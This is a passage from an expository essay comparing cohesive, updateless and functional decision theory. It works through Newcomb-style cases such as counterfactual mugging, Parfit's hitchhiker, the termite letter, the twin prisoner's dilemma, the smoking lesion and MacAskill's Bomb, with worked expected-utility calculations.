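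But the repaired rule no longer prescribes the acts an agent would have bound herself to. The alcoholic would have bound herself to go and not drink, but the rule now prescribes staying at home. Meacham's solution to Satan's Apple also no longer works for anyone with Dreier's constant chance of slipping. If Eve tries to stop at ten slices, she will lose Eden anyway and end up with about −9.001. Taking every slice gives her −9, so that is now the better plan, and she ends up with the same outcome as under standard theory.

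She may reach the same point without any random slips. If she expects to reconsider at slice 11 and take whatever is worth taking, then trying to stop also leads to −9. The repaired rule helps her only if she already trusts herself to keep to a plan. Meacham could say that his original rule required no willpower or foresight, but to apply the repaired rule, she has to predict whether she will keep to her plan.

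Such predictions can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose the alcoholic has a 95 per cent chance of abstaining if she is confident that she will, and a 20 per cent chance if she is not. If she is confident, going is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5, so she should go. If she is not, going is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 20 = −14, so she should stay at home. Her opinion of herself is accurate in both cases, and the rule does not determine which opinion she should form.

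A cohesive theorist could keep both rankings. The ethicist Travis Timmerman describes a comparable view of morality, on which a practical "ought" takes account of a person's shortcomings, so that she sometimes ought, in this sense, to do something wrong now to avoid doing something worse later. The original formula would then identify the plan that the alcoholic ought to be able to carry out, and the repaired one would identify what she should do this evening. She would stay at home, and the best plan would no longer determine her choice.

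## How does updateless decision theory differ from cohesive decision theory?

The alcoholic can work out the best plan and still fail to follow it. A computer program does not have this problem in the same way, because its programmer can settle in advance what it will do with every input. Updateless decision theory, or UDT, models an agent as such a program. Wei Dai proposed it in August 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The forum's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* defines the optimal agent as the one with the best policy, or mapping from observations to actions, as estimated by its prior beliefs. Such a policy is a plan, so UDT, like Meacham's theory, ranks plans from a standpoint that excludes the agent's later observations.

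### Choosing what a program returns

Dai asks readers to imagine that they are the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm, S, has access to its own code and receives an input X, a string of symbols that encodes all its memories and sensory data. It has to return an output Y.

He treats the physical universe as a larger program that runs S as a subroutine. If S returns Y on input X, it does so wherever the universe program calls it with that input. The agent's choice of output also determines the output of any logically equivalent program, including one a predictor has written to model S. The agent therefore treats its choice as determining a mathematical fact and considers everything that depends on that fact.

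S does not know which program the universe is, so its designer gives it a list of candidates and a utility function over the ways they might run. For each possible output Y, it forms credences about how the programs would run if it returned Y, and then chooses the output with the highest expected utility:

EU(Y) = Σ P_Y(E) · U(E), summing over all possible combinations of runs E

S does not conditionalize on X before making this calculation. In Dai's version of counterfactual mugging, S starts with $100, and each result of Omega's coin toss gives a possible run with a weight of one half. If Omega predicts perfectly and S pays, S ends up with $0 in one run and $10,100 in the other, an average of $5,050. If S refuses, it has $100 in both. S still gives the other run a weight of one half when Omega asks for the money, so it pays.

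An updateless agent still behaves in most situations as if it had updated. Dai's example is an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, S states a probability that the ball will be red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that appears. Suppose the first ball is red. What S says next affects its score only in the orderings that begin with red, and in 4/9 of these the second ball is red too. If S states the probability p, its average score for that draw is

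4/9 × log p + 5/9 × log(1 − p)

This is highest when p is 4/9, the credence that conditionalization would give. The orderings that begin with white keep their weight, but they add the same amount to the total whatever S says now.

### From single outputs to whole plans

The 2009 rule chooses an output only for the input that S has received, which can leave copies of S unable to coordinate. Suppose one copy receives input 1 and another receives input 2. Each prints A or B, and they win a prize if the letters differ. The first copy prints A if it expects S to print B on input 2. But the second copy may expect S to print B on input 1, and then it also prints A.

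Dai published a repair in 2010. As McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the revised rule, the algorithm first evaluates every mapping f from inputs to outputs, without using any input:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

M(f, E) is the algorithm's credence that, if it implemented f, the programs would run as E describes. The algorithm selects a mapping f* with the highest score and, when it receives X, returns f*(X). In the example, "A on 1, B on 2" ties with "B on 1, A on 2", but the copies win because they run the same code and so break the tie in the same way.

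The revised updateless rule is stricter than Meacham's because it takes every output from the same f*. Meacham's rule lets an agent perform an act that belongs to any best plan, so she can switch between best plans from one moment to the next. Fred would win his prize under the revised updateless rule, since his f* would include saying "1" infinitely often. The rule gives Eve no stopping point, because no mapping is best for her.

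### What a plan responds to

Meacham's plans assign acts to decision problems, each consisting of the agent's credences, utilities and available acts, whereas updateless plans assign acts to observations. The two kinds of plan usually divide up an agent's situations in the same way, because her credences reflect what she has observed.

Updateless and cohesive decision theory differ when something other than an observation changes the agent. When the Sirens' song alters Ulysses' utilities, he faces a new decision problem, to which a cohesive plan can assign its own act. We then have to ask whether his initial or current utilities should rank the plans. This question does not arise in Dai's updateless design, where the utility function is part of the code and stays the same. Updateless decision theory therefore offers little guidance to people, whose values do change.

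A cohesive agent also needs current credences to find the part of the plan that applies to her. S doesn't, because it can look up the output for X directly. But the lookup requires a definition of what counts as an observation. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), a paper on how to specify good decisions for AI systems, assumes that the sets of possible observations and actions are given. That is reasonable for a program with a defined input, but less clearly so for a person, whose moods and tiredness affect what she does whether or not she notices them.

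### Where the prior comes from

Cohesive decision theory has to specify which credences count as initial, and the options range from an agent's first beliefs to those she ought to have without evidence. In UDT, the prior is part of the agent's design, and Dai introduces it as a way of representing preferences. If the agent's preferences about what happens in one possible universe don't depend on what happens in the others, a probability distribution over the universes and a utility function for each can together represent all its preferences.

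On this reading, the weight of a universe can express how much S cares about it, rather than how likely S thinks it is to be real. An agent that pays Omega after losing the toss then isn't relying on an outdated belief about the coin, because it cares about what happens in both runs. The agent no longer seems to ignore evidence, but we can still ask why it should care about a run it knows it isn't in.

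Treating the prior as part of the design also means that an agent's choice no longer depends on its history. The two robots, one switched on before the toss and the other after, would make the same choice if they ran the same code with the same weights. But the engineer had to choose those weights, and if she wrote the code after seeing the coin land tails, she might have given heads no weight. The question of which standpoint has authority then applies to the designer instead of the agent.

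An updateless prior must also allow uncertainty about mathematics. Credences that obey the standard laws of probability assign 1 to every logical truth, including truths about what a given program returns on a given input. An agent with such credences and full knowledge of its code would already be certain of its own choice. Dai assumes that S has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies imperfect beliefs about mathematics, and he calls the handling of mathematical uncertainty an open problem. Meacham's formula avoids this problem by treating an agent's acts as ordinary events about which she can be uncertain.

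### Cause, evidence and logic

Meacham lets the agent evaluate a plan either by conditioning on it or by imaging on it. Dai's agent considers what would follow logically if its algorithm returned one output rather than another. Soares and Fallenstein treat this logical reasoning as a separate idea from ranking plans, and use a blackmail case to show why a causal theorist might need both.

In their example, a researcher can release a computer virus that will cost him and an AI system $150 million each unless the system pays him $100 million. He predicts the system's behaviour from its code and releases the virus only if he is confident that the system will pay. Causal theory recommends paying once the virus is out, so he expects payment and releases it. If the system instead uses causal theory to rank plans from a standpoint before he obtains the code, it plans to refuse, and he doesn't release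 the virus.

Now suppose the researcher works from a copy of the system's original code. No later decision can influence that copy, so a causal ranking of plans again favours paying, for the same reason that a causal theorist takes both boxes when the predictor read her DNA at birth. But the copy and the system compute the same function, so if we suppose it returns "refuse", both the researcher's prediction and the system's behaviour change.

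It is hard to say what this supposition means. A program that returns "pay" does so as a matter of logic, so we are being asked what would be true if a logical truth were false. Soares and Fallenstein describe one attempt at an answer:

1. List the possible outcomes from best to worst. In the blackmail case, these are losing nothing, losing $100 million and losing $150 million.
2. Starting with the best outcome, look for a plan for which ordinary arithmetic proves "if the algorithm returns this plan, this outcome follows".
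3. Return the first plan for which there is such a proof.

The procedure selects refusing because there is a proof that refusing leads to no loss. Nobody has to find the copies of the algorithm in the world first, because the proof covers them. But the procedure would need to determine whether proofs exist, which no computer can do in general, and it handles chance poorly.

The procedure also has a logical flaw. Consider a program that always prints "Low". We can prove in arithmetic that it does not print "Medium". Since anything follows from a contradiction, we can also prove that if it prints "Medium", the best possible outcome follows. The procedure can then identify "Medium" as the program's best plan, even if "High" would be better. This cannot happen when the procedure evaluates its own choice, because it would then return a plan it had just proved it would not return. Soares and Fallenstein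 still conclude that no satisfactory account of logical counterfactuals exists. The evidential version of cohesive theory does not need one, since it only conditions on the agent's plan.

### Updating and causation as separate questions

In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) show how to separate the question of whether to update from the question of which notion of causation to use. They represent decision problems as diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. The diagrams have one node for the agent's act and another for her decision rule, which determines how she would act after each observation. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the rule to the prediction.

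An *updateful* theory evaluates acts and holds the agent's observations fixed. An *updateless* theory evaluates rules and does not condition on observations. In the evidential case, the two quantities are

E[U | act, observations] and E[U | rule]

A causal theory replaces conditioning with an intervention, which sets the act or rule from outside and works out the effects. *Functional decision theory*, a close relative of UDT developed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, intervenes in a diagram whose arrows represent logical as well as causal dependence.

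This gives six theories. The last column below concerns a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent with the same source code:

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Visible contents | Identical opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful evidential | One box | Both boxes | Cooperates |
| Updateful causal | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defects |
| Updateful functional | One box | Both boxes | Cooperates |
| Updateless evidential | One box | One box | Cooperates |
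| Updateless causal | One box | One box | Defects |
| Updateless functional | One box | One box | Cooperates |

When the boxes' contents are visible, only whether a theory updates affects its recommendation, and all three updateless theories recommend taking one box. Against the identical opponent, only the theory's notion of dependence affects the recommendation, because there is nothing to observe before choosing. The two versions of cohesive decision theory correspond to the updateless evidential and updateless causal rows. But the causal row assumes that the agent's rule can influence the prediction, which a follower of causal cohesive theory cannot take for granted.

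MacDermott and colleagues also find that an agent who evaluates whole rules but conditions on what she has seen will nearly always act as she would have if she had evaluated single acts, so the distinctive advice comes from not conditioning on her observations.

Their version of the visible boxes does not need Meacham's rule about who may play, because the predictor considers only what the agent would do if she saw the million. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, someone who takes one box only when she sees the million gets an average of 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010, while someone who always takes both boxes gets an average of $11,000.

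MacDermott and colleagues think that updateless evidential theory is probably an adequate substitute for functional theory, because the two seem to differ only on problems that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoking lesion. If so, a follower of evidential cohesive theory can get most of UDT's advice without a theory of logical counterfactuals.

### Can the agent care about herself in particular?

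Dai's utilities apply to the histories of whole programs, seen from outside, and nothing in such a history marks one copy of S as "me". *Another attempt to explain UDT* says that "you're all your copies at once", and that someone who wakes up without knowing whether it is Monday or Tuesday can act as if there were no fact of the matter until she finds out.

Meacham's formulas also assign utilities to whole worlds. A person can express ordinary self-interest this way, because a world that contains just one of her can be good or bad for her. Self-interest is harder to express when she has duplicates. Suppose Lefty, the teletransporter duplicate in Los Angeles, can take $100 for herself at a cost of $150 to her duplicate in San Francisco. Taking the money makes the world $50 worse if her utilities count both people equally, but she gains $100 if she cares only about the person she now is.

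To represent the second preference, we have to assign utilities to *centred* worlds, each a world together with a particular person and time in it. We could extend the cohesive formula that uses current utilities in this way. To extend the one that uses initial utilities, we would also have to specify which duplicate inherits Pre's concern for herself.

Dai has acknowledged that UDT rules out values of this kind, and that he did not entirely intend this. He thinks people seem to have such values, and that it is unclear how to allow them without losing what makes updatelessness attractive. He suggests these values could explain why many people find it bizarre to pay Omega. Someone who cares about how things go for her where she is gives no weight to a run in which another version of her collects the $10,000.

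### Reaching the best plan by causal reasoning

Cooper and colleagues change the agent's beliefs about where she is, but not her values. A causal theorist who thinks she might be the predictor's simulation has a reason to take one box. Cooper and colleagues show how far this reasoning extends to predictors that do not literally simulate anyone.

In their model, some parts of the world, called dependants, behave in ways that depend on the agent's policy, which may include choosing at random. The agent gives some credence to being each dependant, and more to those that respond more strongly to small changes in her policy. She then applies causal theory to the act in front of her. A policy is *permitted* if, assuming she follows it, no other act looks better.

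Their theorem applies when the dependants' behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's policy. Then a policy is permitted exactly when no small shift of probability towards any act would increase its expected utility as judged beforehand. This expected utility is evidential, meaning it is calculated by conditioning on the policy. The best policy always passes this test, since no shift can improve it.

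The 95 per cent predictor illustrates the result. Let p be the probability that the agent takes one box. The chance of the million is then 0.05 + 0.9p, and her policy is worth

1,000,000 × (0.05 + 0.9p) + 1,000 × (1 − p)

This rises by $899,000 as p goes from 0 to 1, so always taking one box is best. Now suppose she gives a credence of one half to being the real agent and one half to occupying the predictor's place, where taking one box raises the chance of the million from 0.05 to 0.95. By causal theory, taking one box is better by

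0.5 × 0.9 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $449,500

This is half of $899,000. In general, her causal comparison of acts is proportional to the rate at which her policy would improve, which is why the two methods are compatible.

The theorem leaves open that policies other than the best one are also permitted. Suppose the predictor runs two simulations and fills the box only if both take one box. An agent who expects to take both boxes reasons that if she is one simulation, the other will take both boxes anyway, so taking one box would gain her nothing. If she is the real agent, taking one box would cost her $1,000. Taking both boxes is therefore permitted, although that policy is worth $1,000 and taking one box is worth $1,000,000.

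The smoothness condition also matters, because Cooper and colleagues construct a problem in which a dependant's behaviour changes discontinuously and prove that the best policy is not permitted under any account of self-location that meets two conditions. The first is that the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy of herself that might exist, and takes her act to influence what that copy does. The second is that she gives no credence to being in a situation that has no chance of occurring.

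The result extends to plans that depend on observations, but the agent may then have to give some credence to being a dependant that has not observed what she has observed. In the mugging, she would have to allow that she might be Omega's prediction in a world where the coin landed heads, in which case paying would have a causal benefit. A cohesive agent pays even though she accepts that she has lost the toss, while this causal theorist pays because she is not certain that she has lost.

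### Influence and neglect

Meacham dated a draft of his paper on cohesive decision theory 20 May 2009, about three months before Dai's post on updateless decision theory. Dai describes his theory as a synthesis of ideas from the forum and some of his own.

Soares and Fallenstein trace the idea of choosing a whole policy to Gauthier and to Arntzenius and colleagues. They mention Meacham separately, as having proposed a decision procedure similar to Dai's. They write that the 2004 paper by Arntzenius and colleagues "applied this idea to an infinite decision problem". This is misleading, because Arntzenius and colleagues recommend choosing a whole profile only if Eve decides on all the slices at once or can bind herself. Otherwise they tell her to take every slice, the conclusion that policy selection is supposed to avoid. Gauthier is a closer predecessor, but he lets an agent abandon a commitment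 that has left her worse off than if she had never made it.

MacDermott and colleagues say that choosing a policy, as Gauthier and Meacham propose, is almost the same idea as declining to update, as Dai proposes. In an online exchange with Sylvester Kollin, one reader called Meacham's cohesive theory "basically original UDT". Dai replied that it lacks UDT's view of the agent as an algorithm and is closer to an updateless form of evidential or causal theory. Dai's description is more accurate, because cohesive theory does not use logical dependence, which was central to UDT from the start, and it ranks whole plans, which the original UDT did not do.

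Kollin suggests that philosophers may have discussed cohesive theory so little because Meacham uses it mainly to refute the claim that every decision rule leads to disaster for agents who cannot bind themselves, and mentions its independent interest only in a footnote. This could explain why they overlooked Meacham's theory, but not why they have shown little interest in UDT.

Dai guesses that philosophers take self-regarding values for granted and are less interested in AI, for which such values may be irrelevant or undesirable. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher quoted in *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, attributes much of the lack of interest to a disagreement about what decision theory is for and what words like "right" mean. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a philosopher's referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, identifies a similar difference. According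 to the report, their driving intuition is that we should measure the rationality of a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. The referee instead thinks that people who take one box when they can see the contents are irrational, even though most of them end up with a million dollars.

A simpler explanation is that UDT is unfinished. Dai admits that no one has found a rigorous formulation without serious open problems, and he says he dislikes writing academic papers. Meacham's formulas are much more precise, but they appeared in a paper about binding, where a philosopher looking for a new decision theory might not have found them.

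## Where do cohesive and updateless decision theory give different advice?

Both theories rank plans from a standpoint that excludes what the agent has since observed, and in many problems this alone determines their advice. They can disagree when the best plan depends on how a plan is connected to the rest of the world, or on whether the prior assigns probability 1 to every mathematical truth.

Most published verdicts on the updateless side concern functional decision theory, a relative of UDT in which the agent considers what would follow if its decision procedure had a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, name Meacham and Dai among those who explored similar ideas. They prefer a version in which the agent chooses whole policies, so that version's verdicts are a fair guide to what an updateless agent would do.

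### Paying for a rescue

In Parfit's hitchhiker, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. Nobody can make her pay once she arrives, but the driver can detect lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares value her survival at $1,000,000.

Once she is in the city, both standard theories recommend keeping the money. She is already safe, so paying would neither cause nor indicate anything good. If she knows in the desert that she will reason like this, she cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave her there.

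Now suppose she ranks plans from the standpoint she had before the driver judged her, and the driver is right 99 per cent of the time about either plan. Paying costs her 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990 on average, and refusing costs 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000. An updateless agent and a follower of evidential cohesive theory therefore both pay. A follower of the causal version also pays, as long as following the plan includes having, back in the desert, whatever trait the driver detects.

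Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to commit to an action in advance, it is also rational to predictably act as if one had. They add that the hitchhiker case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with visible contents, yet some philosophers who would pay the driver would also take both boxes. To explain the difference, they suggest that death in the desert is a more vivid image, or that refusing to pay seems like betraying someone who saved your life. They conclude that intuitions so sensitive to framing deserve little trust. But this also weakens the hitchhiker case as evidence for plan-based theories, because paying may seem right because of gratitude.

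### A letter about termites

Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, argue that evidential and causal decision theory both face counterexamples that functional decision theory avoids. The counterexample to evidential theory involves a letter about termites. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay $1,000 if a letter asked her to. The predictor sends the letter only if the house has termites or she would pay, but not both. The letter explains this procedure.

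When the letter arrives, standard evidential theory recommends paying, because if she pays she can be sure that she has no termites and has lost only $1,000, while if she refuses she can be sure that she has them. Causal theory recommends refusing, because paying has no effect on whether she has termites.

Suppose that before any letter arrives, her credence in termites is 2 per cent, and that neither plan is evidence about them:

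| Plan | Termites (2%) | No termites (98%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 | $20,980 |
| Refuse if the letter comes | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing | $20,000 |

She should refuse under both versions of cohesive theory and under updateless theory. Ranking plans therefore changes the evidential theorist's advice, even though the theorist still evaluates each plan by conditioning on it.

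The mistake is more expensive in the original version by Soares and Fallenstein. There, the bad news is a company scandal that has a 0.4 per cent chance of happening and would cost an AI investor $150 million, and the sender asks for $100 million. The plan of paying costs $100.2 million on average, and the plan of refusing $0.6 million. A forum post called *termite dilemma* points out that the sender can check which evidential agents in town have no termites and write to all of those who can afford the fee. People who would refuse receive the letter only when they do have termites, so refusing can look foolish even though the letter did not cause the termites.

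Ranking plans also helps the evidential theorist with a case in which Isaacs and Levinstein think she really does behave like an ostrich. John's captors have tossed a fair coin and will torture him if it landed tails. A light flashes red or green in each of two rounds. The flash is red with probability 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure any later flash is red too. He then forgets the round, and he knows he will act the same way each time he sees red.

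In the version Isaacs and Levinstein calculate in detail, John's credence in torture after a red flash is about 0.867 if he pays and 0.9 if he does not. Standard evidential theory therefore has him pay, since the flash is then weaker evidence of torture. But before the first flash, the chance of torture is one half under either plan, and planning to pay costs him $1.09 on average. A follower of evidential cohesive theory therefore keeps the money, as they say causal and functional theorists would.

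### A twin in another room

The causal version of cohesive decision theory gives different advice from the other plan-based theories in a prisoner's dilemma against a twin. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and both know that they reason the same way. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

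A follower of evidential cohesive theory cooperates because her plan to cooperate is excellent evidence that her twin has the same plan. An updateless agent also cooperates, but because a single decision procedure determines what both she and her twin do. If following a plan has no influence on the twin, causal cohesive theory instead recommends defecting, which pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does.

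MacDermott and colleagues trace this disagreement to the difference between causal and logical dependence. If the twins are programs with the same source code, a causal theorist imagines changing the compiled program on one machine, while a functional theorist imagines the shared code compiling differently on both.

The causal version does not always recommend defecting, though. If someone made the twin by copying the agent after her plan had shaped her character, the plan influences the twin as well. Let c be her initial credence that the copying comes after the plan takes effect. In that case cooperating gains her $999,000, and otherwise it costs her $1,000, so on balance it is better by

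999,000c − 1,000(1 − c) = 1,000,000c − 1,000

She should cooperate if c is above 0.001, which is also the threshold in Greene's calculation for Newcomb's problem. An updateless agent does not need to know when the copying took place.

### When a plan is a symptom

The evidential version has its own difficulty with medical cases such as the smoking lesion, where smoking is a sign of cancer but does not cause it. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, people with the lesion have a 99 per cent chance of a fatal cancer and everyone else has a 1 per cent chance. Smoking is worth $1,000 and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000.

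Causal theory recommends smoking, and evidential theory in its usual form recommends refraining. Functional theory recommends smoking, although it also recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the difference to the predictor having a model of the agent's decision procedure, which the lesion does not have. If the procedure had a different output, the prediction would be different but the lesion would not.

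The advice of the evidential version of cohesive theory depends on how the lesion works. If the lesion only causes a craving, which the agent can notice, then people with and without the lesion can share the plan "smoke if I feel the craving". The lesion affects only which part of this plan applies, so having the plan is no evidence of the lesion, and the agent can plan to smoke. This resembles the "tickle defence" of standard evidential theory, developed by Ellery Eells, on which smoking provides no further evidence of the lesion once the agent has noticed her own desire.

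But the lesion might instead affect which plan a person has. Suppose that half of those who plan to smoke have it, compared with 10 per cent of those who plan never to smoke. The first group has a 50 per cent chance of cancer and the second has a 10.8 per cent chance. Planning to smoke is worth $500,000 + $1,000 = $501,000 and planning never to smoke is worth $892,000, so she should never smoke.

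A medical scan makes this verdict much harder to accept. If the scan shows that the agent does not have the lesion, smoking is no longer evidence that she does, and she may smoke under standard evidential theory. Evidential cohesive theory still ranks her plans without using the scan's result. She could plan to smoke only after a clear scan, but suppose that 30 per cent of people with even this more careful plan have the lesion. Their chance of cancer is 30.4 per cent, so the plan is worth less than $697,000. Never smoking is still the best plan, so she must give up a harmless pleasure because of a lesion she knows she does not have.

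Functional theory avoids this result by excluding correlations that do not run through the agent's decision procedure, but applying it then requires a way to tell which correlations those are. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. This predictor does not model anyone's reasoning, so on the most natural reading of functional theory, the agent should take both boxes. MacAskill thinks that most ways of predicting people are like this, and that functional theory therefore fails to recommend taking one box in most versions of the problem that motivated it.

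MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two systems run the same algorithm. His example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign where ours shows none, and none where ours shows one. If the sign means "positive" there, the two machines calculate the same thing in different notation, but if it means "negative", they calculate different things. He argues that nothing in the machine determines what the sign means, so functional theory's advice depends on an arbitrary interpretation.

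A follower of evidential cohesive theory uses every correlation between her plan and the world, including any with her nationality, so she does not need to identify algorithms. If her initial credences make planning to take one box strong enough evidence that she is Scottish, she may have to leave the $1,000 even though she knows she is English and the box she takes is therefore empty.

### A digit of pi

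Both versions of cohesive theory differ from updateless theory when Omega replaces its coin with a mathematical fact. *Doubts about Updatelessness*, an online essay, calls this problem counterlogical mugging. Suppose Omega picks a distant digit of pi that the agent has never calculated. If the digit were even, Omega would give her $10,000, provided she would have paid $100 had it been odd. Omega shows her that it is odd and asks for the $100.

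With a coin, a follower of evidential cohesive theory pays if her prior gives heads a probability of one half. But this digit is odd in every possible world, so an ur-prior that obeys the laws of probability is certain that it is odd. The plan of paying is then worth −$100 in both versions of cohesive theory, so she should refuse.

Dai's algorithm, which can be uncertain about mathematics, pays if its prior gives each answer a probability of one half. The plan of paying is then worth $4,950, as it was for the coin. A cohesive theorist could get the same result by using a real person's first credences, since no one is born knowing the digits of pi. But she would then have to accept the other drawbacks of first credences, and those credences would break the laws of probability.

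Updateless theory has a problem of its own, because the agent must do some mathematics before she can rank plans. Omega could replace the coin with the second decimal digit of pi, which is 4, and offer the prize for an odd digit. The plan of paying is again best if her prior gives an odd digit a probability of more than about 1 per cent. An agent who ranks plans before working out that pi begins 3.14 may have to pay, while one who does the calculation first will refuse. If Omega used the sum of two and two, an agent uncertain enough about the answer to favour paying could hardly be trusted to calculate expected utilities.

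An agent who is updateless about mathematics must therefore start out ignorant enough to value the lost prize but competent enough to compare plans. *Doubts about Updatelessness* reports that this problem has made its participants less confident that full updatelessness is achievable. Until someone specifies the prior, we can say only that an updateless agent pays if she began with enough uncertainty about the digit.

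### A bomb in plain sight

MacAskill uses a case called Bomb to argue that functional decision theory can give terrible advice. An agent who will never meet anyone again must take one of two open boxes. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. The left box is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right box. The predictor makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) cases, and left a note saying that the agent would take the right box.

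Both standard theories recommend the right box. According to MacAskill, functional decision theory recommends the left one. If the agent's algorithm returned "left", it would also have returned "left" in the simulation, and there would be no bomb.

Suppose that the simulation also sees a bomb, and that the agent would pay up to D dollars to avoid this death. Always taking the left box costs her D × 10⁻²⁴ dollars on average. If she instead plans to take the right box whenever she sees a bomb, the predictor will almost certainly put a bomb in the left box, and she will pay $100. The first plan is better unless D is above 10²⁶. If she values her life at $10 million, always taking the left box costs her far less than a cent on average. Evidential cohesive theory therefore agrees with functional theory that she should take the left box.

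The causal version can give different advice. If the predictor died before the agent was born, no plan of hers can affect where the bomb is, so her best plan is to take the right box if she sees a bomb and the left one if she does not. Isaacs and Levinstein describe cohesive theory as recommending what you would have wanted to bind yourself to at the beginning of your life, before anyone made a prediction. On that description, she should take the left box even in the causal version. But Meacham's formula doesn't guarantee that her initial standpoint comes before every prediction.

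Suppose she is unsure about the order of events, values her life at $10 million, and has a credence of one half that there is a bomb if her plan cannot affect it. Let c now be her credence that the prediction comes after her plan takes effect. Always taking the left box has an average cost of about 5,000,000(1 − c), and taking the right box when she sees a bomb has an average cost of 100c + 50(1 − c). Always taking the left box is better only if c is above 0.99998. In Newcomb's problem, a credence just above 0.001 was enough for her to take one box, because she was risking only $1,000.

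### The verdicts side by side

The assumptions in the second column apply only to the three plan-based theories, because the two standard theories use the agent's current credences. A dagger marks a verdict that follows from a theory's definition but is not taken from a published discussion of the case. The cohesive verdicts on the twin case are those that MacDermott and colleagues give for updateless causal and evidential theory. The cohesive verdicts on the lesion case without a scan follow Greene.

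| Case | Assumption about the prior | Causal | Evidential | Cohesive causal | Cohesive evidential | Updateless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker | Precedes the driver's judgement, which the plan can influence | Refuses | Refuses | Pays† | Pays† | Pays |
| Termite letter | Precedes the letter; the plan is no evidence of termites | Refuses | Pays | Refuses† | Refuses† | Refuses |
| Twin | The plan cannot causally influence the twin | Defects | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
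| Lesion | The plan is evidence of the lesion but does not affect it | Smokes | Refrains | Smokes | Refrains | Smokes |
| Lesion, clear scan | As above, and the prior excludes the scan | Smokes† | Smokes† | Smokes† | Refrains† | Smokes† |
| Digit of pi | Cohesive: certain of all mathematics. Updateless: one half for each answer | Refuses† | Refuses† | Refuses† | Refuses† | Pays† |
| Bomb | Excludes the sight of the bomb and the note; the plan cannot causally influence the prediction | Right | Right | Right† | Left† | Left |

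Under these assumptions, causal cohesive theory differs from standard causal theory only in the hitchhiker case. Causal cohesive theory would also recommend cooperating with the twin and taking the left box if the agent's plan came early enough to influence the copying and the prediction.

### How strong is the objection from Bomb?

MacAskill bases his objection on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of what each act will bring her should choose the act with the highest utility. She can make this choice without a theory of expected utility. An agent violates the principle if she takes the left box when she is certain that it contains a bomb.

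One reply is that nobody should be certain of what she sees. MacAskill answers that a similar principle could apply to people who are nearly certain. However, standard evidential theory can violate such a principle too. Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the agent would seem to see a bomb when there was none. If she takes the left box, either the predictor made a mistake (probability 10⁻²⁴) or she misperceived (probability 10⁻⁹). Her credence in a bomb, conditional on taking the left box, is therefore only about 10⁻¹⁵, and evidential theory recommends taking it. Yet she may be nearly certain that there is a bomb, because she is nearly certain that she will take the right box. The evidential verdict in the table depends on her being certain of what she sees.

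As Schwarz describes it, functional theory runs into trouble because a functional theorist considers what would happen if an option were the right choice according to the theory, whereas a causal theorist considers what would happen if she chose it. His example is Newcomb's visible boxes, where an agent who can see a million and a thousand dollars would get both if she took both. The gap is wider in Bomb, where the left box would almost certainly have been empty if functional theory recommended it, but this agent will burn if she takes it.

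Defenders reply that this treats the prediction as independent of the decision. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, one of several online defences, compares the agent and the predictor to a calculator and a person who predicts its answer to 34 + 42. The answer and the prediction both depend on the same function. On this view, the agent's procedure runs twice, once in the simulation and once in front of the boxes, and if it returns "left", there is almost never a bomb.

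That is a good argument for having such a procedure. It does not help an agent who has the procedure and sees a bomb anyway, since she is in the one case in 10²⁴ where the predictor made a mistake. A defender has to say that she should still take the left box, because her policy was worth the risk. MacAskill can agree that the risk was worth taking but deny that this gives her a reason to take a box that will burn her.

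She might instead suspect that she is the simulation. If she expects to take the left box, a real agent like her would see a bomb only once in 10²⁴ cases, whereas the simulation always sees one. She should then be almost sure that she is the simulation, so taking the left box would hurt nobody and save her real counterpart $100. If she expects to take the right box, a real agent would see a bomb too, so she might be real and should avoid the left box. Either expectation gives her reason to act as she expects, as in Cooper and colleagues' treatment of Newcomb's problem. This defence works only if the simulation is detailed enough to share her experiences, and it changes the case by making her uncertain whether the bomb can hurt her.

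A follower of evidential cohesive theory has fewer replies, because she does not claim that her decision settles what the predictor did. She accepts that the bomb is there and takes the left box because her initial credences favour a plan that includes doing so. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* similarly interprets Bomb as a question about cooperating with one's past self, and reaches the same recommendations as functional theory. But the agent may never have considered the problem before, in which case she has no actual commitment to honour.

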